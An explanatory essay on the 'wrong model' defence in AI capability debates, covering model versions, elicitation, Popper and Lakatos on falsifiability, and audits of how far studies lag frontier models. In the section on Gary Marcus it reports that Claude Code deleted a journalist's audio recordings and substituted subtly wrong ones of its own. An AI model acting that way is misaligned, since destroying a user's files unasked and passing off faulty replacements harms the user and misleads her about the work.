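# The "wrong model" defence in debates about AI capability

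## What is the "wrong model" defence, and who uses it?

Researchers test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on tasks like giving medical advice or writing software. When they report a failure, a common reply is that it does not count because the model tested was outdated, weak or badly set up. This is the "wrong model" defence, and journalists, company founders, AI researchers and AI companies all use it. They often have a point, since developers now replace their models every few months and academic publishing takes longer.

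*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues in a team led from the University of Oxford, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people work out what is wrong with them and what to do about it. It found that people often came away with the wrong answer. In a typical exchange in February 2026, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, pointed out that the participants had used only three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. Axios reported his objection in *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* and added that OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT on to GPT-5.2. Axios raised the same doubt about a study led by a Brown University researcher, which had prompted models including Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku and concluded that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. Mark Finlayson,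 a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life", because a better system may appear the week after publication.

Roose was right about the models, but it is harder to say whether newer ones would have changed the result. Science News reported in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the tested models did well when the researchers questioned them directly but badly when members of the public did. A model with more medical knowledge would not obviously fix this problem, though one that asked better follow-up questions might.

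The strength of the defence also depends on how broadly someone words the finding. A capability claim is a statement that AI, or a named model, can or cannot do a task. "People using GPT-4o often failed to identify the condition" is a capability claim about one model, and no later release makes it false. "AI gives wrong health advice" is a class-level claim, a conclusion about AI in general drawn from tests of particular models. Roose's objection has real force against claims of this kind.

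### The terms of the dispute

A model version is one named release of a model, such as GPT-4o. New versions now come out often. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol on 17 November.

A snapshot is a dated copy of a model version that does not change after release. OpenAI tells developers on its *GPT-6 Astra* reference page that a snapshot lets them "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behaviour stays consistent. The name of the image model gpt-image-2-2026-04-21, for example, includes its date. Other names are pointers, and the model they lead to can change. OpenAI's "chat-latest" leads to whichever model ChatGPT's paying subscribers currently get, and OpenAI changed that model on 6 August, 7 October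 and 24 November 2026. (OpenAI calls this pointer a snapshot too.) Results can shift even under a specific version name. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images, and it advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

Companies sell several models at once, and a model's tier is its place in that range, from small and cheap to large and expensive. GPT-6 Sol launched at twenty times the price of GPT-6 Luna. Tiers shift as the range grows. In July 2026 OpenAI's top model was called Sol, but by September Astra ranked above it. The term "free tier" refers to a subscription plan, and only indirectly to the model that comes with it. The frontier is the set of the most capable models publicly available from any company at a given date.

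Many current models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and a reasoning setting controls how much of this they do. OpenAI lets developers raise the setting for difficult work and lower it for routine questions within a single conversation. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act in steps. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses for programming. In November 2026 OpenAI released healthcare configurations, which pair its existing models with a harness for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources to search. Two teams could now put the same medical questions to GPT-6.2 Sol and get different results because only one used that harness.

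Elicitation is everything testers do to get a model's best performance, including their choice of prompts, settings and tools. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as breaking a task into parts in the prompt, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times as much computation to train the model. A researcher who asks one plain question may therefore greatly underestimate what the model can do.

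### Four forms of the defence

Roose's objection is an example of the old-model form, in which someone claims that the tested version is out of date and that a newer one would succeed. Release dates are enough to check the first claim. The second needs a rerun, meaning a repeat of the earlier test on newer models with the same materials and scoring, and in Axios' account Roose offered none. Ideally, the rerun includes the old model too, to show that the test still behaves as it did, but that model may no longer be available. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 17 February 2026, eight days after the Oxford study came out, as the shutdown date for chatgpt-4o-latest, one variant of GPT-4o.

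Some people dismiss a study because of its age alone. The physician Vinay Prasad, in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, called a June 2026 comparison of medical AI tools "already obsolete" because its most recent tests dated from February. He argued that accuracy matters less than speed and access to patients' records, and that academic medicine is too slow to study these products at all. He did not argue that newer versions would rank differently. Hardly any peer-reviewed study could be published quickly enough to meet a four-month limit.

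In the weak-tier form, the defender claims that the researcher or disappointed user tried a cheap model when a stronger one, available at the same time, would have managed the task. Anyone with access to both models can check this without waiting for a new release, by running the same test on both in the same week. The size of the gap depends on the subject and changes from month to month. In June 2026, OpenAI's free default model performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's health evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, so the defence would have had little force against a critic who had tested the free model on health questions. The next month, OpenAI began offering its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to paying customers but not to free users.

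A defender can also accept the choice of model and blame the set-up, claiming that better elicitation or a better harness would have turned the failure into a success. Testers can check this by keeping the same snapshot and changing the prompt, the tools or the reasoning setting. OpenAI used this defence against a study in which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested how well the company's health chatbot, ChatGPT Health, judged the urgency of medical cases. A company spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, while the researchers had asked for a single recommendation from a single prompt.

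How much a poor set-up matters depends on what the researchers wanted to learn. It is a serious objection to the claim that a model cannot do something. It is a much weaker objection to a study of what the public gets from a product, because members of the public write clumsy prompts themselves, and the Oxford team deliberately included such people in its experiment. OpenAI made a different complaint about the Mount Sinai study, which was that the test was less natural than ordinary use. A test with realistic conversations could show whether that made the results worse.

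In the next-model form, the speaker accepts that the failure is real but predicts that a coming release will remove it. No current test can check this prediction, and later tests can do so only if the speaker has named a task, a date and a standard of success, which people seldom do in conversation.

### Who makes the argument

The weak-tier form is nearly as old as paid chatbots. In a December 2023 passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, described asking his audiences which version of ChatGPT they had used. Almost everyone raised a hand for the free version, but for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, "almost no one raises their hand". Mollick thought that by giving away the "bad" AI, OpenAI had kept most people from seeing why the minority who used advanced systems were so excited. He was explaining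 a difference in public impressions. A show of hands is reasonable evidence for that, but it would not be enough to dismiss a study.

All four forms appear in *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), a widely read February essay by Matt Shumer, who runs the AI writing company OthersideAI. Shumer told readers who had found ChatGPT unimpressive in 2023 or early 2024 that they had been right at the time, but that current models were "unrecognizable from what existed even six months ago". He said most people were using the free version of AI tools, which was "over a year behind", and compared judging AI by free ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone. He warned paying users that their apps often default to a "faster, dumber model", and that most of them ask quick questions when they should hand over real work, with context, and try again if the first attempt disappoints. He also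 predicted that if a model "even kind of works" on a task today, then almost certainly "in six months it'll do it near perfectly".

Parts of this are easy to check. In Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026), the columnist Jared Newman called the "over a year behind" figure "provably false" and argued that people can learn a lot about the state of AI without paying. Shumer's remark that most people use free versions supports both sides. If it is true, most first-hand opinions of AI come from free products, as Mollick feared, but a failure in a free product also reaches more people than a success in an expensive one. The forecast is easier to test than most because it gives a date. Anyone who had written down a task that half worked in February could have tried it again in August. Elsewhere, Shumer wrote that people who still argued that progress had stalled had not used the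 current models, had a motive to play them down, or were relying on experience from 2024. This leaves out anyone who had used the current models carefully, had nothing to gain, and disagreed.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, gave a more careful version in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he described two groups who talk past each other. One group tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes. The other uses the latest models professionally, in harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code, for programming, mathematics and research. Willison (2026) added that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model, which gave its own knowledge cutoff as April 2024. People who spoke to ChatGPT that spring were therefore using an old, weak model, which many of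 them would not have guessed.

Karpathy also made a point that limits the defence, though people who repeat his first point tend to leave it out. He argued that even the best models available to paying customers had improved dramatically only in some domains. One reason he gave is that companies improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a reward strengthens whatever worked. This works best where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program passes its tests, and much less well for writing, where quality is hard to score. His other reason is that the checkable domains are worth more to business customers, so companies put more of their people on them. If Karpathy is right, "you tested an old model" is a strong reply to a finding about code but a weaker one to a finding about prose or advice.

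Health advice does not fit neatly on either side of that line. A conversation with a patient can't be checked automatically the way code can, but OpenAI reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It also reported that its newer models are better than older ones at seeking missing context from the user, which is close to the weakness that the Oxford study exposed. So Roose's objection may well have been correct in substance. Establishing that would still require testing the newer models with members of the public, because a lower rate of factual errors does not show that people leave the conversation with the right answer.

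### The complaint against it

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disputed Shumer's factual claims in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. He objected that Shumer gave no data for his claim that the newest systems write whole applications without errors. Shumer had also cited a benchmark from the research group METR, which measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, without mentioning that the standard for success is 50% and that the tasks are about coding. Marcus also described the experience of the journalist Kelsey Piper, who is often optimistic about AI but had found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted recordings of English sounds that she had obtained for an app and replaced them with subtly wrong ones of its own.

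The old-model form of the defence doesn't apply to an argument like this, because Marcus was writing about the systems that Shumer praised. Marcus also conceded that something had changed and that users could leave the most recent systems to work alone for longer. The two men still disagreed about how often the results were right. Shumer found them "usually perfect", but a friend of Marcus's, whom Marcus described as very skilled at coding, found that they were right "sometimes". The friend thought this made the tools more dangerous, since people stop checking work that looks right. Marcus's criticism that Shumer had ignored several papers on the reasoning errors of AI models was weaker. One of them, from Apple, was already more than half a year old, and Shumer could have given the standard reply that it tested old models.

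Other critics object more to the repetition of the defence than to any single use of it. In *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now* (2025), the programmer who writes as Glyph said that when he got a bad result from a free model, people told him to use a paid one. When he used ChatGPT, they recommended Claude, and when he used a chatbot, they recommended an agentic tool, which acts on the user's computer. He called this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, then retreats to a modest one when challenged. "What configuration, exactly, would let me make a categorical claim about these things?" he asked. In January 2026, he published *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must*, whose first rule is that nobody should tell him to "just" use a better model, a more recent version or a cleverer prompt.

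His question deserves an answer, and a defender who cannot name a configuration whose failure would count has not said much. But each of the replies he lists could be right, and they probably came from different people, none of whom had promised that the free model would work. Glyph admitted to having "woefully little experience with these tools", and he saw that another bad afternoon with a small model and poor tools would not address what his opponents believed. Armin Ronacher, a fellow programmer who answered him courteously, attributed the difference between their experiences to having learned over time how to use the tools. This is a set-up defence that counts the user as part of the set-up, and it is hard to test because a critic cannot easily show that he has practised enough.

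Glyph's stronger argument is about averages. He compared AI coding tools to a slot machine, where a photograph of a jackpot doesn't refute the claim that players lose money overall. Defenders often answer a claim about typical results with an example of a best result. A single success refutes the claim that a model can never do a task, but it doesn't show how well the model does on average. Showing that a newer or more expensive model has a better average requires measuring it.

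The next-model form attracts the most mockery. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Steve Krouse, who runs a coding platform, coined the term "hype coding" for focusing so much on what is coming that one loses sight of what works now. For a hype coder, he wrote, "any limitation in the technology can be chalked up to a 'skill issue'", or else the next release will solve it next week. He noticed that, together, these two excuses can explain away any failure. The post is satire and names nobody.

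People also disagree about who should do the testing. Mollick has said he would like critics to try as hard as they can to make AI work, arguing that science calls for the most stringent test. Emily Bender, a computational linguist and co-author of a book against AI hype, refused in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), saying it is not her job to do technology companies' "beta testing for them". Her refusal is consistent with her aims, which concern the industry's harms and politics. But it does not help a critic who wants to claim that a model cannot do something, because that claim depends on somebody having tried hard to make the model do it.

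Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, thinks outside studies remain necessary even when they lag. "The only checks on AI system development are internal to the firms themselves," she told Axios. She also described large asymmetries of power between those firms and the people who try to study, regulate or seek redress from them. The old-model form of the defence can widen that imbalance, because if age disqualifies every outside study, the evidence about current models comes mostly from their makers. OpenAI's 71% figure, for instance, comes from the company's own monitoring of billions of health messages a week, which no university can repeat. Finlayson told Axios that the companies spend their time producing models that respond to problems others have observed. Where that happens, a study of an older model may be part of the reason the newer one does better.

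The Mount Sinai researchers themselves acknowledged in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* that they had assessed ChatGPT Health at a single point in time and that its performance might change with later updates. They took this as a reason for more independent evaluation and plan to test updated versions.

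## Does the defence make claims about AI impossible to refute?

OpenAI may have updated ChatGPT Health again by the time the Mount Sinai team publishes its next results, and critics such as Glyph suspect that this could go on indefinitely. Their worry is that the "wrong model" defence makes claims about AI unfalsifiable, which means that people state or defend them so that no possible observation would count against them. This is true of one kind of claim. Most practical disputes are about other kinds, and whether those can be refuted depends on how much the defender is willing to commit to.

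### One success against any number of failures

Compare "some language model can do X" with "no language model can do X", where X is a task such as finding the break clause in a lease. Let M(t) be the set of models that companies have released by date t. The set only grows, because a company can withdraw a model but cannot undo its release. Let S(m, e) mean that model m does X when testers use elicitation e. In symbols, the two claims are:

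- Some model can: ∃t ∃m ∈ M(t) ∃e S(m, e)
- No model can: ∀t ∀m ∈ M(t) ∀e ¬S(m, e)

The first claim is that at least one combination of date, model and elicitation gives a success, and the second is that none does. A single success proves the first claim and refutes the second. No number of failures can refute the first or prove the second, because the next model or a better prompt might still succeed.

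In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) called statements of both forms "unilaterally decidable", meaning that observation can settle each of them in only one direction. No observed event can contradict "there are white ravens", because nobody can search the whole world, past and future, for one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the similar example that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Scientific laws have the opposite form. Popper pointed out that the conservation of energy amounts to a ban on perpetual motion machines, so one working machine would refute it. He therefore counted laws as scientific and isolated existential statements as "metaphysical", his word for claims that observation cannot refute.

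When a defender answers every failure by pointing to another model, the defender's claim that AI can do X becomes unfalsifiable. The critic's claim that no model can do X remains falsifiable, since one success would refute it. No amount of testing can establish the critic's claim, but that is a different problem, and every law of physics shares it. So if Glyph wanted his categorical claim to cover all models, present and future, no configuration he tested would establish it, and his opponents are not to blame for that. He could still put the claim forward as a conjecture and invite people to refute it.

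A conjecture earns credit by surviving serious attempts to refute it, and Popper wanted people to try as hard as they could to overthrow their own solutions. Mollick asks much the same of AI's critics. Someone who tests "no model can do X" on a cheap model with a single careless prompt has hardly tried to refute it. The "wrong model" defence is most reasonable in such cases, because it identifies tests of the universal claim that have not yet been run.

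### Claims that observation can settle both ways

Few people need to know what all possible models can do. Popper distinguished laws, which cover an unlimited number of cases, from statements about a finite class, such as the claim that no human being now living is taller than eight feet. Given enough time, someone could check that claim by measuring everybody. "No model released by 1 December 2026 can do X" is similar, provided that it also lists the allowed ways of prompting and setting up the models. With 40 models and five set-ups, testing 200 combinations would cover the whole claim. Without the list, the claim could never be fully checked, because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. Retired models also leave a gap, since nobody can test them any more.

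The same limits make the defender's claim refutable. "Some model available today can do X in one of these five set-ups" is false if all 200 combinations fail. Popper made a similar point about the element hafnium. Chemists could not test the bare statement that an element with atomic number 72 exists, and they searched for it in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. A defender who adds a date, a price range or a type of harness to "some model can" likewise tells people where to look, which makes the claim easier to test.

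The word "can" is also ambiguous. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, distinguishes between a capability being completely absent from a model, partially present, and robustly present. One good review of a lease rules out complete absence, but someone who tells a solicitor that AI can review leases usually means that it does so reliably.

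Claims about dependability are statistical, and evidence can count for or against them. If a named model succeeds nine times in ten, three independent attempts should all fail about one time in a thousand. Such a run is always possible, so the two sides have to decide beforehand how unlikely a run of failures must be before they reject the claimed rate. A run that unlikely would then count as refuting the defender's claim. Glyph's slot machine was about claims of this kind, and the white raven argument does not protect them from refutation.

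Failures that cannot refute a claim may still make it less likely. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) warned that positive results on well-designed tests were "much more reliable" than negative ones. Yet it took some failures seriously because they had persisted despite good-faith attempts to get better behaviour. Its example was the handling of negation, which looked at the time like a systematic weakness. It saw few grounds for predicting whether or when such limitations would go away. A defender could not have dismissed those results merely by saying that failures never prove a model lacks an ability.

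### The regress in numbers

The repetition that annoys critics follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a study takes T days to appear, counting from the day the researchers run their tests on the newest model, and that companies release a notable new model every r days. When the study comes out, the number of newer models is roughly

N ≈ T / r

Suppose that the time from test to publication (T) is 300 days and the time between model releases (r) is 50 days. Six newer models are available by the day of publication, and a defender can name any of them. The researchers rerun the test on the newest one and publish after 100 days, by which time two more have been released. They then automate the procedure and publish the next report in ten days. T/r is now 0.2, so if they start at random moments, about one report in five will already be behind when it appears. If they start on the day of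 a release, they have 40 days after publication before the next release makes the defence available again.

How many releases a study lags behind depends heavily on which releases count as notable. OpenAI's release dates between September and November 2026 were 19 days apart on average. At that rate, a 300-day study would be about 16 release dates behind. If a defender counted only the top tier, Astra, the gap between releases would be 75 days and the study would be four releases behind. A defender could call the study outdated on either count, but a lag of 16 sounds much more damning.

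N is the number of untested models. All six models in the example might fail in the same way as the old one, so the arithmetic explains why the defence is always available but gives no reason to think it is correct. If a model did X in 2024, it is still true in 2026 that some model can do X, however many newer ones there are, whereas a failure in 2024 doesn't show whether the newer models would also fail. Slow publication therefore weakens the evidence of people who report failures much faster than the evidence of people who report successes.

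Faster publication does not answer the next-model form of the defence, because even if the publication delay T were zero, there would be another release to wait for. The defender can keep appealing to the next model until a newer one succeeds, which refutes the universal claim that no model can do the task, or until the defender names a model whose failure would settle the matter.

### Why blaming the model is not a trick

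It would be convenient for critics if naming another model were always an evasion. But no experiment tests a claim on its own. Suppose that a defender believes H, that current AI can find break clauses in leases, and that a model then misses them. H predicted success only in combination with several other assumptions:

- A₁: the tested model is a fair example of current AI
- A₂: the prompt made the task clear
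- A₃: the harness gave the model the whole lease
- A₄: the scoring was correct

To stay consistent, the defender must give up at least one of the five statements, but logic doesn't determine which. Popper conceded that a failed prediction counts against the whole system that produced it, including both the theory and the starting conditions. The idea goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains his thesis that theories yield predictions only with the help of auxiliary hypotheses, so when a prediction fails, scientists can change either. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold any statement true "come what may" if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere.

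Sometimes the auxiliary assumption really is wrong, as it was for anyone who tested GPT-6 Sol on images before OpenAI fixed the bug. Critics also blame auxiliary assumptions when a model succeeds, for instance by attributing its score to peculiarities of the test questions.

Quine also observed that people tend to disturb their beliefs as little as possible. When one cheap model fails, the smallest change is to drop A₁, which is sensible. If ten models from four companies fail with different prompts, a defender can still keep H by finding something wrong with every test, but doing so disturbs more beliefs than giving up H would.

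Popper admitted that a theory's logical form alone cannot show whether it is open to refutation, because that also depends on how its supporters treat it. He therefore proposed rules for how scientists should behave. He listed several ways of explaining away a failed test, and they resemble the replies to AI studies. One can add an assumption (the model was too weak), change a definition (that is not what "AI" means any more), or doubt the experimenter, as in the "skill issue" of Krouse's satire. One can also appeal to future discoveries, which is close to the next-model form of the defence. Popper thought scientists could disregard a bare appeal of this kind. He thought those who doubted a repeatable experiment should either accept it or answer it with a counter-experiment, which in disputes about AI usually means a rerun, and that they should add an assumption only if it made the theory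 easier to test.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks. An ad hoc rescue is a change that saves a claim from a failed test without adding anything new to test. Popper's example was the hypothesis of Fitzgerald and Lorentz that moving bodies contract, which they introduced to reconcile the physics of their day with the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. He wrote that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. In a later footnote, he accepted the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's correction that it did have some, and kept the case to illustrate that a hypothesis can be more or less ad hoc. Before calling a defence ad hoc, a critic should look for testable consequences that the defender has not spelled out.

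### What the reply adds

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to keep a theory that has failed a test, and he judged them by what they did next. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he imagined a follower of Newton who sees a planet stray from its predicted path. The Newtonian blames an unseen second planet. When telescopes do not find it, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and when a satellite does not detect the cloud, he blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments.

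Lakatos meant this as a picture of good science, though it reads like a parody of excuse-making. Each excuse gives astronomers something definite to look for that the previous version of the theory did not predict. He called a series of changes progressive if every change adds such predictions and, at least occasionally, some come true. He called it degenerating if the changes only reinterpret the failure.

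Replies to AI studies divide in the same way. "The model was too small" implies that a larger model from the same range will do better on the same leases. "It saw only extracts" implies that the same snapshot will do better with the full text. "The field is moving fast" implies nothing about leases. The prediction should also be one that the other side would not make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lakatos gave a theory no credit for predicting what everyone already expected. Most critics would agree that next year's model will score somewhat higher, so a defender gains little by predicting it. A forecast that errors will fall below 5% does separate the two sides if the critic expects them to stay above 20%.

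Lakatos' best historical case closely resembles a "wrong sample" defence. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at 35.5 times the weight of hydrogen, did not fit. Prout's supporters replied that chemists were weighing impure substances, and they worked on better ways of purifying them. In 1860 Jean Stas, who had measured the weights very carefully, concluded that the idea was completely unfounded. In the twentieth century Ernest Rutherford's school showed that an element can be a mixture of chemically identical kinds of atom with different weights, so the samples had been impure in a sense that Prout's supporters had not imagined.

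The story partly supports defenders, who may be right to persist through many failures. Persistence was useful in this case because it led to more laboratory work. But the dispute took almost a century to settle, and Lakatos could tell which side had been making progress only because he knew how it ended. He thought a degenerating line of research could always recover, so his standard sets no point at which a defender has lost. It helps a researcher decide whether an idea is worth pursuing, but a hospital that must decide this month whether to rely on a chatbot needs an answer about the product it can buy.

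Lakatos also judged series of theories rather than single ones, which makes sense of the complaint about repetition. One appeal to a newer model is little evidence either way about whether the defender is evading. Someone who has made five such appeals has a poor record if none of the named models succeeded. But a critic like Glyph, who hears from many defenders, cannot fairly blame one of them for another's failed predictions.

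### Monsters and Scotsmen

A defender can also change what the words mean. Lakatos called refusing to count an awkward example as a genuine case "monster-barring", and he grouped it with the evasions that Popper wanted to ban. He drew on geometry, where a rule associated with Leonhard Euler applies to any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. Under this rule, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is two. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, but one can protect the rule by denying that the hollow cube is a real polyhedron. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if such restrictions go far enough, the rule covers only the solids that obey it and becomes an empty truth.

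The philosopher Antony Flew invented the best-known example of the move. In *Thinking about Thinking* (1975), he imagined a Scot who reads about a sex maniac in Sidcup, near London, and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads that a Mr Angus MacSporran of Aberdeen has done something worse, and announces that no *true* Scotsman would do it. Flew thought the Scot should have withdrawn his claim or weakened it to one about most or some Scots.

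People readily call the "wrong model" defence an example of this fallacy, often wrongly. Flew's Scot makes a universal claim, and MacSporran is a counterexample to it. But if a defender has said only that some model can read leases, a model that can't is not a counterexample. The comparison works when the original claim was general, such as "AI reads leases as well as a lawyer". A defender who responds to a failure by saying that the claim was about frontier models has narrowed it. This is the retreat Flew recommended, provided that the defender admits to it and stops making the wider claim to others.

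How the defender decides which models to exclude also matters. "Frontier model" can be a legitimate category because release date, price and public rankings are all fixed before anyone runs the lease test, whereas the only evidence that MacSporran is not a "true Scotsman" is his crime. If a defender concludes that a model is not frontier *because* it failed on leases, the claim becomes true by definition, like the rule about polyhedra that covers only those that obey it.

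### Testing a particular use of the defence

Critics can reasonably ask anyone who uses the defence which model and set-up should have been tested, what result they predict, and what result would make them concede. The last question resembles a challenge that Flew put to religious believers in 1950 and restated in Philosophy Now's *Letters to the Editor*: what would have to happen for them to count it as a disproof of God's love or existence? He complained there that people had misread him as calling religious statements meaningless, when he wanted believers to make clear what they meant. Critics should likewise not dismiss a claim about AI as meaningless because its defender has no answer. The defender may still be right about the model, but has not yet given anyone a way to find out.

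Suppose a study gives 100 leases to a small, cheap model, which misses the break clause in 38 of them, and the researchers conclude that AI cannot safely review leases. A defender replies that they should have used the same company's largest model, on sale the same week, with reasoning set to high and the whole lease attached instead of extracts. She predicts that this model will miss the clause in no more than five leases, and says that if it misses more than 15, she will accept that the choice of model and set-up does not explain the failure.

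This is a sound use of the defence, and somebody with the leases could check it in an afternoon. If the large model misses three, the general conclusion is doubtful, although the finding about the small model stands. If it misses 22, her prediction has failed. She may then name another model, but that is a second prediction, and the first still counts against her. Nine misses would not settle the question, which is a reason to set the two thresholds closer together. She has also changed the model, the reasoning setting and the documents at once, so a good result would not show which change mattered. Running the small model on the full leases as well would help to separate their effects.

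A second defender answers the same study by saying that nobody serious uses that model, that current ones are far better, and that the next release will fix whatever they still get wrong. He names no model and gives no number. If a current model fails a test, he can still say that the next release will fix it. As it stands, his defence is an ad hoc rescue, even if all of it turns out to be true. The critic can give him a chance to make it testable by asking which current model he means and how many clauses it would miss. If he replies that models change too quickly for testing any particular one to be useful, he can't rely on tests either, and has no grounds for saying that current models can read a lease.

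## How far behind the frontier are the models that studies test?

Four audits published in 2026, covering thousands of studies, all found that most research tests models that trail the best ones available. The size of the gap depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, and most papers don't include that date.

The largest audit is *Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor (2026). They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, and found 112,303 papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that had tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They also coded a sample by hand to check the screening. The papers covered medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, along with a large mixed group.

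### The gap in capability

To say how far behind a model is, they needed one scale for models that had taken different tests. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The index estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. In the standard form of such a theory,

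expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Two models that never took the same benchmark still get comparable scores, as long as other models link their benchmarks together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method and also uses it to look for sudden accelerations in AI progress.

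The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a model that scored five points higher than another could complete tasks roughly twice as long in METR's tests.

Gringras and Salahshoor compared the highest-scoring model in each paper with the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. Across the 12,668 papers for which they could do this, the median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat less than the roughly 12 points they give for a typical step between major generations of the same product. On Epoch's rough conversion, a gap of 10.45 points means the frontier model could handle tasks about four times as long as the tested model could. About one paper in six tested the frontier model itself, while in a quarter of papers the best model tested trailed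 it by more than 16 points. The median gap was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education.

The gap between the frontier and the models tested in papers grew by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the tested models were improving too, at about two-thirds of the frontier's pace.

### Missing test dates

Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the audit could read stated when the tests took place. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. The choice matters because the frontier keeps moving. If a paper from December 2025 tested GPT-4o that autumn, the right comparison is with GPT-5 and its rivals. If the tests took place a year earlier, GPT-5 did not exist and GPT-4o was much closer to the best model available. The audit repeated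 its calculation with different assumptions:

| Assumed days from test to publication | Median gap (points) | Growth in gap (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 (main analysis) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 | 3.83 | 1.83 |

For the 746 papers that gave a date, no assumption was necessary, and their median gap was only 3.52 points. This figure may be lower because the typical delay is much longer than the assumed 180 days, or because papers that state their dates are unusual. Medical papers gave a date far more often than coding papers, and the papers with readable full text came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024. The median gap was only 2.21 points in 2024, compared with 12.63 in 2023 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. It is unclear from the data how much each reason contributes. It is therefore safer to say that the typical paper trailed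 the frontier by between 3.5 and 10.5 points on the day of the test than to quote the larger figure alone.

Vague model names cause a similar problem. In 2,659 papers, the researchers wrote "ChatGPT" without a version for at least one of the models they tested, and the main analysis treated this as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest plausible candidate. Leaving those papers out reduces the median gap to 7.49 points. Assuming that they all used the best OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT reduces it to 2.21, but that is surely too generous. The full text of 189 of the papers named the model. Treating "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo had exaggerated the gap in 119 of them and made no difference in the other 70.

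Gringras and Salahshoor's evidence that studies test models behind the frontier is much stronger than their evidence for how far behind those models are. The median gap stayed positive under every assumption they tried, and when they replaced Epoch's index with two other measures of capability.

### Old models and cheap models

A tested model can trail the frontier because it is old, which Gringras and Salahshoor call temporal lag, or because it was never its maker's best model, which they call tier lag. Testing GPT-4 in 2026 is an example of temporal lag, and testing GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available is an example of tier lag.

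The audit counted a tier lag when the tested model's family included a more capable model that was available by the test date and had come out within 90 days of the tested one. This applied to 4,014 papers, nearly a third of those with a measurable gap, and their median tier lag was 12.63 points. The median could not have been negative, because only papers with a better alternative in the same family were included. It therefore shows how much better the alternative was, and is not evidence that researchers in general choose weak tiers.

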